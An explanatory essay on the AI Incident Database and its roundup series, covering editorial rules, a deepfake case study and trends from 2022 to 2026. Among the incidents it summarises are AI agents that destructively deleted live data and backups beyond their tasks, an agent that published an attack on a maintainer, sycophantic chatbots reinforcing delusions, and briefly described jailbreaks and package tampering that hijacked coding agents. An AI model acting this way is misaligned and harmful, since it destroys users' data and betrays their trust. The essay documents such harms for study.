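# The AI Incident Database's "AI Incident Roundup" series

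## What the AI Incident Database records, and how an incident gets in

The AI Incident Roundup is a series of blog posts in which editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) summarise newly added incidents and comment on the patterns they see. The database is a public archive of harms and near harms involving AI systems, which its editors compile mostly from press coverage. The series began as a newsletter in September 2022 and is now quarterly. Each edition covers a batch of numbered records. The *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (Atherton, 2026) covers 148 of them, Incidents 1471 through 1618. The months in a roundup's title are those in which the editors created the records, and the events themselves may be much older.

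### Where the database came from

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, began work on the database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that aviation and nuclear power had long collected their failures to learn from them, while AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record. The database opened to the public in November 2020 as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies, with both companies and civil-society groups on its board. Several people had already been keeping informal lists of AI failures. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant, Sam Yoon, took links from two of these lists, drew search terms from the links and read the results that looked relevant in the first three pages of a Google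 search. The archive held more than 1,000 source documents at launch.

The AIID took aviation safety as its model. McGregor (2020) explained in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that in aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of one. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone first. McGregor partly credited the industry's practice of recording and studying both for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. The AIID adopted this practice but uses "incident" more broadly, to include even fatal crashes such as those of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 (Incident 3). It also followed the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list of software security flaws in giving each case a permanent number that anyone can cite.

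US law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents, which expert investigators then examine, but in 2020 no law required anyone to report an AI failure. The founders therefore told readers to treat the collection as a sample of "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require reports of some serious cases, though McGregor notes that the infrastructure for collecting and sharing such reports at scale does not yet exist.

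By July 2022 a new non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, was running the database. Schwartz (2022), in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*, announced that it had reached full staffing on 12 July, with people in California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam. The founders chose the name "Collaborative" because they expected companies and governments to collect and share incident data alongside them. That has not happened in the way they hoped. McGregor attributes much of this to liability, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use a company's candid account of how its product hurt someone against the company.

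McGregor is now the Collaborative's executive director. Daniel Atherton, who holds a doctorate in English and teaches at Georgetown University, is the lead editor and has written the roundups since 2024. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists only these two as incident editors. Its leaderboard lists 902 new incidents contributed by Atherton and 93 by the next named person, Khoa Lam. Atherton's searches and judgement therefore shape much of what the roundups summarise.

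### Reports, incidents and their neighbours

The current rules are in version 2 of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), dated 1 October 2026. The guide is newer than nearly all the records and every roundup except the latest. Much of it documents practices that developed after the first version, and the editors do not routinely revise old entries.

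The database distinguishes between reports and incident IDs. A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice, and editors must preserve its wording. An incident ID is a numbered record written by the editors, with a title, a description of about 500 characters, a date, and fields for the people, organisations and systems involved. One ID can hold many reports. Incident 3 already had 18 in 2020, and McGregor thought it useful to have so many because people disagreed over how far the technology and how far human factors had caused the crashes. A second outlet's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response is normally added to the existing record. The 148 new IDs in the roundup for May to July 2026 are therefore a count of events as the editors divided them, not of articles.

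Under the guide's definition, an *AI incident* is an alleged event that harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment and that implicates an AI system. An *AI issue* is an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. For example, a paper demonstrating a theoretical attack on a type of model is an issue, but using that attack on a real target may produce an incident.

The second category, issues, came out of a backlog of reports. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces had deployed at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors knew of no specific Palestinian the system had misidentified, so they could not record an incident on that ground. The system's existence arguably violated privacy and other rights, but human guards might impose much the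 same harm without it. Classifying the reports as issues let the editors keep them in the archive without settling that argument.

The same paper introduced the *variant*, a distinct event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. A popular text generator can fail thousands of people in the same way, and writing a full record for each would overwhelm the editors. Editors may still open a separate ID when grouping would hide a difference worth finding, such as in location or institutional response.

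A *near harm* is a case where an AI system helped create a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, but something outside the system stopped it. This is narrower than the everyday "close call". For example, it is a near harm if a robot thrashes about until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked.

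### The test for AI's part in the harm

Before opening a record, editors must confirm that a specific event occurred, that an AI system is identifiable, that the system helped cause the event, that harm or credible near harm followed, and that at least one source supports the essential facts. The harm does not have to be serious. For example, a court filing that someone had to correct can qualify. Inconvenience alone does not qualify, even if an outage affects thousands of chatbot users.

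Causation is the hardest criterion to judge. Atherton and McGregor have editors apply a but-for test, asking whether much the same harm would probably have happened without the AI system's action, inaction or output. If so, they exclude the case. For example, if a company gathers employee data to train an AI model and then leaks the data through ordinary weak access controls, the leak doesn't qualify because AI did not cause it. Deliberate misuse does qualify, even if the tool worked exactly as its makers intended, and the AI system need not be the sole or main cause of the harm.

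Newspaper articles can only partly settle a test like this. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, concede that the question is counterfactual and may be impossible to answer. Even the company running a system may have kept inadequate logs, or lost them. The test therefore depends heavily on the word "probably". It works well for excluding stories in which AI is incidental, but much less well where a person, an institution and a machine all contributed.

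### Dates and cautious titles

Each record carries an incident date, which is meant to be the date of the event and not of its entry in the database. Editors take the first of these that the evidence supports:

1. the day the harmful event occurred;
2. in an ongoing episode, the day harm first occurred;
3. in a bounded series of acts, the earliest identifiable one;
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation;
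5. the first public report of the harm;
6. as a last resort, the publication date of the source on which the editor based the record.

Some harms cannot be assigned a single date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the faulty components came into use. They also could not say when the harm ended, because many of the children had gone into foster care.

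At first incidents had no titles, because McGregor expected descriptions to change as facts emerged and doubted that the Partnership's corporate and non-profit members would agree on wording. Today every incident has a title, and many contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", because the guide's governing principle is that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate them. Editors read sources but do not question witnesses or inspect code, so "reportedly" means that they are relying on someone else's account, not that they doubt the story. A claim from a pending lawsuit stays "alleged", and so does one that ended in a settlement without admission. If a court or regulator has formally found a violation, the title may state the finding outright.

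### One record: Incident 1246

An incident at the Norwegian bank DNB is a good example. On Tuesday 21 January 2025, managers at its Singapore office received a suspicious WhatsApp message from someone posing as the finance chief, Ida Lerner. Managers at other foreign offices received similar messages in the names of Lerner and the chief executive, Kjerstin Braathen. The messages proposed a meeting about a new product. According to BankShift's *DNB exposed to sophisticated deepfake attack* (2025), the manager in Singapore alerted the security department, which saw clear signs of fraud and let the meeting go ahead to learn the scammers' methods. At the meeting, held on Microsoft Teams two days later, deepfakes (synthetic or altered video, images or audio imitating a real person) of both executives appeared, and the fake Lerner asked for a transfer of several million Singapore dollars. The bank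 broke off contact when payment instructions appeared on screen.

That article is the only report attached to the record, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1246* (2025). The incident clearly involves a specific event and a real target, but it is harder to tell whether it would have happened without AI. DNB's own review found that the scammers had taken sound and picture from genuine recordings online and played them on a loop, yet its security chief also described an attacker who adapted the interaction as it went on. BankShift does not reconcile the two accounts. The meeting could hardly have worked without AI if the scammers synthesised Lerner's request, but AI would have played a smaller part if they only replayed old clips. Given this uncertainty, the phrase "Purportedly AI-Generated" in the record's title is appropriate.

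No money moved, so the case can only count as a near harm. The people who stopped the payment were bank staff, independent of the scammers' software, and Atherton and McGregor give a similar example, in which a bank employee steps in just before the victim of a voice-cloning scam sends the money. But DNB's staff had recognised the fraud before the deepfakes appeared, and the bank went through with the meeting to study the scammers, so it was not about to pay them. The classification is defensible if it covers the whole episode from the first message, when a less alert manager might have played along. The case is still a weaker near harm than the record's short description suggests, because the description leaves out the bank's decision to go ahead knowingly.

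The role fields look like this:

| Field | Entries in Incident 1246 |
|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Deepfake technology developers; Synthetic audio generation technology developers |
| Alleged deployer | Unknown scammers impersonating DNB Bank officials; Scammers |
| Harmed or nearly harmed | Kjerstin Braathen; Ida Lerner; DNB Bank employees; DNB Bank |
| Implicated systems | Microsoft Teams; Deepfake technology; Synthetic audio generation technology |

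The developer field lists only general classes because nobody has publicly identified the tool used to make the deepfake, and the guide forbids editors to guess at a company. Microsoft Teams is listed among the systems because the meeting took place on it, but this does not mean Microsoft developed the deepfake. Version 2 discourages "Unknown" labels like the one in the deployer field, where "Scammers" alone would now be enough.

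The date field gives 21 January 2025, the day of the first messages, which fits the rule for a bounded series. The editor's note beneath it still gives 3 February, the day BankShift published, which looks like a leftover from an earlier choice of date. Atherton added the record on 22 October, nine months after the event.

If a second newspaper had covered the same meeting, its article would have been added to Incident 1246 as a second report, not counted as a new incident. Coverage of a police investigation would go there too. If the same gang targeted another bank, that would be a new event. Because the software is unidentified, the editors could not safely call it a variant, and would more likely open a new ID and link the two incidents as related.

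The record then appeared in the *AI Incident Roundup* for August to October 2025. Atherton (2025) wrote that the bank had "reportedly recognized and stopped" the attempt, which is fair to the source. Elsewhere in the same edition, Atherton wrote that the case showed that "real-time multi-actor deepfakes are now operational". That is a strong claim to base on one article and on footage that the bank itself believed was looped.

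## From monthly newsletter to two-month review, 2022 to mid-2025

The first edition, posted on 12 September 2022, covered July and August. Its Spanish version, *Informe de incidentes de IA de julio y agosto de 2022* (Schwartz, 2022), has three paragraphs of introduction and then a list of 80 new incident IDs under nine headings. Only seven of the events had happened in those two months. The edition had nothing like Atherton's later commentary on the DNB case.

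According to the AI Incident Database's blog index, Janet Schwartz wrote the first 12 editions, nine of them with the editor Khoa Lam. Atherton wrote the next 15, from the edition for March 2024 to the one posted in August 2026. The newsletter came out monthly from September 2022 to April 2023. Schwartz and Lam then combined May and June in one edition, posted on 18 July 2023.

No edition covers July to December 2023. The blog published nothing between 19 July 2023 and 9 January 2024, when Atherton published *Deepfakes and Child Safety*, a survey of incidents from 2023 and the responses to them. The editors kept adding records in the meantime. The last list of 2023 ends at Incident 554 and the next begins at 613, so anyone relying on the newsletter would have missed up to 58 incidents. Schwartz returned for January and February 2024, and then Atherton took over. Editions were monthly again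 until July 2024, and two-month editions began with August and September.

### From lists to commentary

Schwartz (2023), in *User Story Spotlight*, wrote that the newsletter should cover incidents that had emerged in the last month, new reports on older incidents, and anything else the editors had added. A list is enough for this purpose, and subscribers got little more than that for most of the first two years.

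The early monthly editions did explain a few cases. In the AI Incident Database's *AI Incident Roundup for September 2022* (2022), Schwartz and Lam described four incidents, covering what happened, how the AI worked, how it caused harm and who was involved. They compared GPT-3, the OpenAI text generator that preceded ChatGPT, to a phone's autocomplete. One incident involved a delivery robot that crossed a police cordon (Incident 350). They wrote that a human operator had taken control of the robot and decided to cross the tape, so the case might well fail the but-for test in today's guide.

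The October edition included an incident in which users of the Chinese social media site Weibo evaded its censorship model with misspellings and slang (Incident 377). The editors recorded Weibo and the Chinese government as the harmed parties. Schwartz and Lam added a note that calling something a harm did not mean the wider community had to prevent it.

These explanations soon became shorter. The December edition kept only "What happened?", and from March 2023 most entries were just titles. Schwartz and Lam introduced a "Trending in the AIID" section in February 2023, but two months later their commentary on 21 new IDs was only two sentences long. Schwartz opened the February 2024 edition by explaining how editors tag companies' official responses to an incident, then listed 16 titles without naming a trend.

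Atherton's first edition was hardly more detailed, with one paragraph on incidents, another on how to navigate the website, and ten titles. The larger change came in June 2024, when Atherton sorted 37 new incident IDs into six categories and discussed more than a dozen cases, while warning that they were "a snapshot of a far greater and likely unknowable total". The table shows how the format changed.

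| Edition | New IDs listed | Form | Trends the authors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2022 | 80 | Short introduction; list by topic | More reports from US roads; bias in surveillance |
| March 2023 | 17 | Two paragraphs; list by topic | A "deluge" of deepfakes; privacy enforcement |
| March 2024 | 10 | One paragraph on incidents; list by date | A "significant uptick" in deepfake misuse |
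| June 2024 | 37 | Case discussions; counts by category | New misuse in education; more advanced scams |
| August–September 2024 | 47 | Four themed sections | Sexual deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud |
| October–November 2024 | 49 | Continuous commentary | Growing complexity and scale of misuse |
| June–July 2025 | 62 | Long essay in themed sections | Loss of trust in identity and information |

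Atherton reported 46 incidents for August and September 2024, but the list runs from Incident 760 to 806 without a gap, which makes 47.

The table understates growth between its last two rows. The list for October and November 2024 ends at 855 and the one for June and July 2025 starts at 1091, leaving 235 numbers for the six months between. That is about 39 a month, compared with about 25 in October and November. Atherton put February and March 2025 alone at "almost a hundred". Much of the increase is probably because the editors had more time for other cases. Atherton reported in the next edition that they had cleared most of their initial backlog by around November 2024. The increase is therefore poor evidence that AI was causing 50% more harm.

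### Deepfakes: fraud, elections and sexual images

The first edition listed only two IDs under deepfakes. One was about users of the forum 4chan who made celebrity pornography with the image generator Stable Diffusion (Incident 314). By March 2023, Schwartz and Lam were listing 7 of 17 IDs under that heading. Several of the early cases involved cloned voices. A fraudster used an imitation of their son's voice to trick a Canadian couple out of thousands of dollars (Incident 492), and a British journalist got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice (Incident 485).

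In February 2023 Schwartz and Lam expected a very large number of such cases and planned to index them as variants of existing incidents. For fraud at least, the editors did not do this on a large scale. In the list for June and July 2025, at least 20 of the 62 titles describe scams that used a synthetic face or voice, each under its own ID. An unknown caller imitated Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, in messages to at least five senior officials. Atherton described this as a variant of two earlier cases but still listed it separately, as Incident 1141. The deepfake totals would have been much lower if the editors had followed the original plan.

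The losses can't be added up either, because some entries cover more than a single event. The lists include a company that lost $25 million to a deepfake of its finance chief (Incident 634) and a Taiwanese fan of the entertainer Andy Lau who lost about $81,000 (Incident 739). But Incident 800 is a statistic that 53% of American and British businesses reported deepfake scam attacks in 2024, and Incident 795 covers fake Elon Musk videos in general, which had reportedly contributed to billions in fraud.

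Political deepfakes dominated the first half of 2024. In January, robocalls with a fake Joe Biden voice misled Democratic voters in New Hampshire (Incident 628). In the April list, 13 of 17 titles contain the word "deepfake", most of them about elections. Campaigners in India and Indonesia had used deepfakes of dead politicians, including the former Indonesian president Suharto (Incident 669). Atherton noticed that journalists were starting to cover many deepfakes in one story, and some incident IDs likewise came to cover many deepfakes. Incident 666 covers a single video of Moldova's president, while Incident 674 covers manipulated media in the elections of more than 50 countries.

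Atherton wrote in the same edition that these deepfakes were "distorting democratic processes". The records mostly show that clips circulated, and a clip can circulate widely without changing many votes. Atherton was more careful by the end of the year, conceding in a discussion of Russian disinformation around Moldova's EU referendum (Incident 840) that the harm of such campaigns is hard to define and measure. Atherton thought the harm was clearer in cases like that of a student in Argentina accused of making explicit images of classmates (Incident 848).

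Schools come up repeatedly in the roundups after Atherton's January 2024 survey. Police in Florida arrested two middle-school students under a new law for allegedly making deepfake nudes of classmates (Incident 652). Similar images targeted 22 students at a school in Illinois (Incident 765) and 50 girls at one in Australia (Incident 797). Of the 47 incident IDs in the August and September 2024 batch, 11 involved AI-generated sexual images. Three of those 11 were backfilled, including a 2018 attack on the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub (Incident 769).

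Only one of the 62 cases from June and July 2025 was of this kind, in which a man in Delhi was arrested over images of his former girlfriend (Incident 1132). The editors had searched for old cases in 2024, and Atherton does not mention any decline in the commentary on the later batch, so the lower count is weak evidence that the abuse had become less common.

### Chatbots: from wrong answers to harmed users

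The series covered ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released it. In the edition for November 2022, Schwartz and Lam reported that people had posted thousands of its incorrect answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers (Incident 413). They also mentioned Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot the company withdrew within 24 hours in 2016 after it produced racist tweets.

Two months later Schwartz and Lam sorted the ChatGPT incidents into six groups: academic dishonesty, malware development, easy "jailbreaking" (getting round the system's restrictions), exposure of data labellers to graphic content, fake citations, and quality assurance. The groups did not include psychological harm to users, which appeared in the next edition. Subscribers to Replika, an AI companion app, said their companions had abruptly forgotten shared memories or begun rejecting sexual advances, and that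 this had affected their mental health (Incident 474).

*Why ChatBots Go Rogue and AI Risk Checklists* (McGregor, 2023), sent to the database's mailing list that March, cited the roundup as showing that large language models, the technology behind such chatbots, made up "a huge proportion" of reported incidents. The latest edition at the time had 9 of its 26 new IDs under that heading. "Huge" overstates a share of about a third, though that was a lot for a product type that had barely appeared the previous summer.

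Chatbot errors were also starting to hurt individuals. ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery (Incident 507), and a lawyer cited precedents in court that ChatGPT had invented (Incident 541). In May 2023 Vice reported that the US National Eating Disorders Association would replace its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa. The association took Tessa down within days because it had reportedly given harmful advice (Incident 545). Schwartz and Lam used the case to explain how an "issue", in the database's terms, can become an incident.

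The January 2024 batch was milder. The delivery company DPD's chatbot swore at customers (Incident 631), and a car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 (Incident 622).

The list for October and November 2024 included a far graver allegation, that a chatbot on Character.AI, a platform where users create and talk to artificial characters, had influenced a teenager towards suicide (Incident 826). Atherton's commentary focused on two cases in which users had built chatbots of dead people without consent. It mentioned Incident 826 in half a sentence, only as an earlier case involving the same company, and did not state what had happened.

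By the June and July 2025 edition, such harm had its own section. Chatbots had reportedly reinforced the delusions of several users (Incident 1106), and ChatGPT had validated an autistic user's theory of faster-than-light travel before the user was hospitalized (Incident 1151). Atherton linked the pattern to sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to mirror its user's beliefs and mood. This explanation is plausible, and chat logs can show that a system went along with a delusion, but press accounts can seldom establish whether the user would have become as ill without the chatbot. In the section's third case, ChatGPT wrote ritual scripts with instructions for self-harm (Incident 1149), but neither the incident's title nor Atherton's discussion identifies anyone who followed the instructions.

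### Vehicles and other machines

Vehicles made up the largest group in the first edition, with 15 of the 80 incident IDs, ten of them about Tesla. Schwartz attributed the growing number of reports to more deployment and competition among makers of autonomous vehicles. Only one of the 15 events, a Tesla's fatal collision with a motorcyclist in Utah (Incident 271), had happened in July or August, and the other 14 were older events that had been backfilled. The best-known physical injury of that summer involved a chess-playing robot in Russia that broke a child's finger during a match (Incident 241).

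After that, the roundups list few vehicle incidents. In January 2023, firefighters smashed the front window of a Cruise robotaxi to stop it from driving over their hoses (Incident 459). The March 2023 list had no vehicle cases. In the ten-item list for March 2024, Atherton highlighted a Waymo robotaxi's collision with a cyclist (Incident 647) as a sign of continuing safety concerns.

On 2 October 2023, during the gap in the series, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged the person 20 feet. The newsletter didn't include this serious accident until the June 2024 batch, as Incident 726. The same batch had a single ID for a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents (Incident 711). Two months later, Waymo cars that honked at one another all night in San Francisco also received one ID (Incident 794), so a count of vehicle IDs gives the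 honking the same weight as the fatal Autopilot accidents.

The October and November 2024 list included a Baidu robotaxi that allegedly hit a pedestrian in Wuhan (Incident 821), a delivery robot that injured a university employee in Arizona (Incident 813) and a tram whose brakes failed in Saint Petersburg, injuring several people (Incident 847). Atherton did not discuss any of them in the commentary. The June and July 2025 list had no vehicle or robot accidents.

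### Which harms attract attention

By mid-2025 the commentary had become an essay that quoted the poet Joseph Brodsky and the theorist Guy Debord. Atherton argued that press coverage acts as "a distorting lens", making some harms look exceptional and others minor. The main example was Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whose posts praising Hitler drew heavy coverage and a rapid response (Incident 1146). Deepfakes supporting the military ruler of Burkina Faso drew much less of either. Atherton also pointed to North Korean IT workers who had allegedly used AI-altered photographs and chatbot-assisted interviews to get jobs at Western companies (Incident 1118). The scheme's use of AI went back to 2021.

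The batch partly corrects the imbalance. Grok's posts have one ID, while the Burkina Faso material has six, one of which (Incident 1094) covers at least 294 music videos. But the editors knew about Burkina Faso because fact-checkers and reporters had written about it. Atherton acknowledged that the database depends on the press for its evidence.

The roundup did not discuss the last ID in the batch, Incident 1152, in which an AI agent reportedly ran destructive commands on the coding platform Replit during a freeze on changes and wiped out live company data. An AI agent is a system that acts on files or other software as well as producing text.

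## The quarterly editions since August 2025: fraud, chatbots, vehicles and AI agents

The AI Incident Database posted the first four quarterly roundups between 8 November 2025 and 11 August 2026. They list 101, 108, 109 and 148 new incident IDs respectively, covering every number from Incident 1153 to Incident 1618. The commentary shrank as the lists grew. The first edition quotes more than half a dozen theorists, and the fourth consists almost entirely of lists. In May 2026, Atherton gave AI agents that delete data, like the one on Replit, a section of their own.

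### Reading incidents as texts

Atherton used the edition for August to October 2025 to test whether literary and cultural criticism could help explain incidents. Each of its seven themed sections has a summary, a "reflective analysis" and a list of IDs, so readers can get the facts without reading the theory. Atherton saw two pressures across the incidents: the automation of misrepresentation and the fragility of guardrails, the restrictions meant to keep a system from doing harm.

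The French critic Roland Barthes used the term "language-robbery" for taking over a familiar form and making it serve another purpose. Atherton applied this idea to workplace software. Malware authors had tampered with a set of programming packages so that the AI coding agents on developers' own machines reportedly searched for passwords and keys (Incident 1210). A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot allegedly let users have files summarised without leaving an entry in the audit log (Incident 1218). The comparison suits the tampered packages, because the attackers hijacked a trusted tool. It fits less well with the former contractor in New South Wales who reportedly uploaded a spreadsheet with personal data on up to 3,000 people to ChatGPT (Incident 1228), which looks like carelessness.

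The sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" for the social drive to standardise everything in the name of efficiency. The incidents here involved convenience features that exposed data, such as a share-link feature that reportedly left more than 100,000 chatbot conversations open to the public (Incident 1186). Ellul's idea helps explain why a company would build such a feature. It is less useful for explaining how a hiring platform reportedly exposed the data of around 64 million applicants (Incident 1179), because the reported causes were a default login and a weak programming interface. Those are conventional security failures, so the case might not qualify as an AI incident under the but-for test in the current guide.

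The theory adds more to the section on young people and self-harm. Lauren Berlant, an American literary scholar, wrote of "cruel optimism", a person's attachment to something that stands in the way of their flourishing. Families had described chat logs that allegedly showed suicidal thoughts or harmful role-play before a death or serious harm (Incidents 1192 and 1200, among others). Atherton argued that what feels like empathy in such exchanges is often the user's own pain reflected back, so the comfort attaches the user to something that deepens their distress. This goes further than the earlier explanation, sycophancy, because it suggests why the person keeps talking. It is still an interpretation of chat logs, which Atherton conceded do not always establish causation.

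In the same section, Atherton criticized OpenAI's estimates that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that model updates had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in several areas of mental health (Incident 1253). Atherton objected that OpenAI was presenting harm as a rare error, when the danger may lie in building systems to simulate care and hold attention. That is a fair worry, but the 0.05% estimate can't settle it, because it measures how often such signs appear in messages rather than how often the chatbot made matters worse.

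The essay's most useful source is probably the writing scholar Anis Bawarshi, who holds that genres help to decide what counts as authority. Readers trust a court filing partly because they assume that someone has checked it, and a language model can reproduce the look of a filing without the checking. This explains well the reported fake citations in a murder case in Victoria, Australia (Incident 1184), and in a Deloitte report to the Australian government (Incident 1193). It also fits later cases, such as the false citations that Britain's Crown Prosecution Service reportedly filed in two extradition appeals (Incident 1603). By contrast, Maurice Merleau-Ponty's philosophy of perception adds little to the report that bystanders in Chengdu could not open the doors of a crashed Xiaomi car to rescue its driver (Incident 1232).

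### Fraud as a business

Atherton left out the theorists in the next edition, posted in February 2026, and wrote more bluntly, "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model." The scams follow fixed steps: scammers fake a video in which a politician, broadcaster or business leader endorses an investment, spread it through large social networks, and lead people who respond into a sales funnel that ends in a money transfer. The videos are cheap to make, so the scammers can keep adjusting them to whatever draws clicks and reuse the scheme in country after country.

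In that batch, 5,000 Swedes lost 500 million kronor (more than $50 million) to fraudulent deepfake investment advertisements (Incident 1256), and a British widow reportedly lost $600,000 to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa (Incident 1285). Meta's automated advertising systems reportedly brought in revenue from fraud on a large scale (Incident 1268).

"Business model" is a claim about how the fraudsters organise themselves, and a list of victims is weak evidence for it. Records from later in 2026 are stronger evidence. In the August edition, Atherton listed an investment-scam network that reportedly used 15,500 web domains (Incident 1486) and a software platform reportedly used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds (Incident 1589). "Default" is harder to defend, because an archive of AI cases cannot show what share of fraudsters use deepfakes.

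Atherton wrote in May that Aisha Down had taken up the argument in a February 2026 article in *The Guardian* on industrialised deepfake fraud. This is Atherton's own account, though the timing makes it plausible. The article doesn't necessarily confirm the argument, since it may only repeat the database's reading of press reports.

In the May edition, which covers February to April 2026, Atherton refined the argument by observing that scammers can easily reuse a template in another country, but usually feature someone whom people there already trust. In Albania, a purportedly AI-generated video used the emergency physician Skënder Brataj and the journalist Blendi Fevziu to promote a "miracle" cream (Incident 1451). A Croatian case used the footballer Luka Modrić (Incident 1456). In London, Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust warned of purported AI videos in which its clinicians appeared to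 endorse weight-loss patches (Incident 1405).

Nine of the 22 scam IDs in that edition come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, in a region where Atherton had been searching the media for missed cases. But the observation about trust doesn't depend on the count. Someone who follows only English-language news would probably never hear of a fake endorsement by an Albanian doctor. Atherton added that a sick person who sees such a video may change their beliefs about treatment as well as lose money to the scam. That is a reasonable fear, but there is no example in the discussion of a patient to whom this happened.

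### Agents with access to files

Seven of the 109 IDs in the May edition concern agents and other software tools that went wrong while doing ordinary work. An agent in the coding tool Cursor reportedly deleted the live database of the company PocketOS while working on a test environment (Incident 1469). Google's Antigravity reportedly erased a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project cache (Incident 1433), and Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop (Incident 1441).

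In each case someone had given the agent a legitimate task and enough access to do serious damage. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands a request may destroy data along with the backups needed to restore it. At DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, Claude Code reportedly deleted the infrastructure, the database and the stored snapshots (Incident 1424).

Some of the seven are much milder. One agent completed a programming task that a project's maintainers had set aside to help a new contributor learn (Incident 1470). Another, named MJ Rathbun, allegedly published a blog post attacking a maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib who had closed its proposed code change (Incident 1373). Ars Technica covered the dispute, then retracted its article, which had presented purportedly AI-generated text as direct quotations from the maintainer (Incident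 1392).

Atherton separated these failures from five cases in which people deliberately used AI against a victim. In one, someone reportedly jailbroke Claude to help steal Mexican government data (Incident 1430). The division is sensible because tighter permissions may prevent a malfunction but won't stop a determined thief. It works less well for an agent that breaks into a third party's system during an authorised test, and several such cases became public that summer.

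### Plain groupings

By August 2026 Atherton had largely stopped drawing general lessons from the batch. Atherton sorted the incident IDs into ten groups, each with a one-sentence description, and changed the heading "Trending in the AIID" to "Patterns in This Batch". The table lists these groups beside the eleven in the May edition.

| Category | May 2026 edition (109 IDs) | August 2026 edition (148 IDs) |
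|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Privacy, identity and likeness | 12 | 12 |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| Legal, journalistic and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Chatbots and harm to people | 9 | 11 |
| Policing, public services and institutional decisions | 7 | 8 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
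| Agent and workflow failures | 7 | 11, including cybersecurity |
| Cybersecurity and hostile use | 5 | In the row above |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 | No such category |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | No such category | 5 |

The two columns are only roughly comparable because the categories changed. The August figure for agents, 11, includes cybersecurity, which May listed separately. May's combined total was 12, including 7 for agents. The new economic category includes an allegation that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs disproportionately selected employees on protected leave (Incident 1584). The counts also depend on what Atherton searched for, most obviously in politics, where a special effort on Kosovo added many IDs.

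The largest proportional rise is in incidents involving physical systems. Vehicles had almost disappeared from the roundups by mid-2025, but 11 of the 18 physical-system incident IDs in August 2026 concern robotaxis, seven of them Waymo's. One Waymo car reportedly entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway (Incident 1544), and another reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin (Incident 1543). The February edition already had five Waymo cases, including reports that cars passed stopped school buses at least 19 times (Incident 1300) and that a car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica (Incident 1361).

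In several of these records, the car met something unusual, though Atherton's groupings don't make this explicit. Waymo vehicles allegedly added to gridlock during a power cut in San Francisco (Incident 1326), and a Zoox vehicle reportedly drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke (Incident 1602). This may point to a real weakness, but the roundups give no figures for miles driven, so they cannot show whether robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. Some of the causes are also uncertain. The record of a fatal crash into a Texas home relies on a Tesla driver's reported statement that driver assistance was on (Incident 1552).

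Chatbot cases rose modestly, from 9 to 11, but their subject changed. Of the five that Atherton discussed in May, four were about harm to the user, including a California teenager who reportedly died of an overdose after seeking guidance on drugs from ChatGPT (Incident 1370). The fifth concerned a school shooting in British Columbia, and OpenAI is accused of failing to alert the police after ChatGPT flagged violent chats (Incident 1375).

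Six of the 11 incidents in the August list involve violence or threats against other people. ChatGPT allegedly aided the planning of a mass shooting at Florida State University (Incident 1487) and was reportedly used to plan a stabbing at a school in Finland that injured three pupils (Incident 1489). Five of the six have incident dates between February and May 2025, so the list is poor evidence of a new wave of violence in mid-2026. An attacker's use of a chatbot for planning also doesn't show that the attack depended on it, since the attacker might have found much the same information elsewhere.

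### Plausibility or superintelligence?

Atherton ended the February edition by describing the dominant threat pattern as "industrialized plausibility", a combination of easily produced realism, wide distribution and weak verification. Atherton wrote that it "should not be thought of as 'superintelligence'", meaning AI far more capable than people.

This describes the database's contents fairly well. Scams are the largest category in both columns of the table. Political fakes and false citations also work by looking credible, and the three categories together account for 48 of 109 IDs in May and 71 of 148 in August, a little under half each time. Sexual images fit the thesis less well. Someone reportedly made and sold AI-generated sexual images of at least 400 minors at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico (Incident 1266), and such images can humiliate a child even if everybody knows they are fake.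 Atherton acknowledged in May that authenticity can be secondary to the damage.

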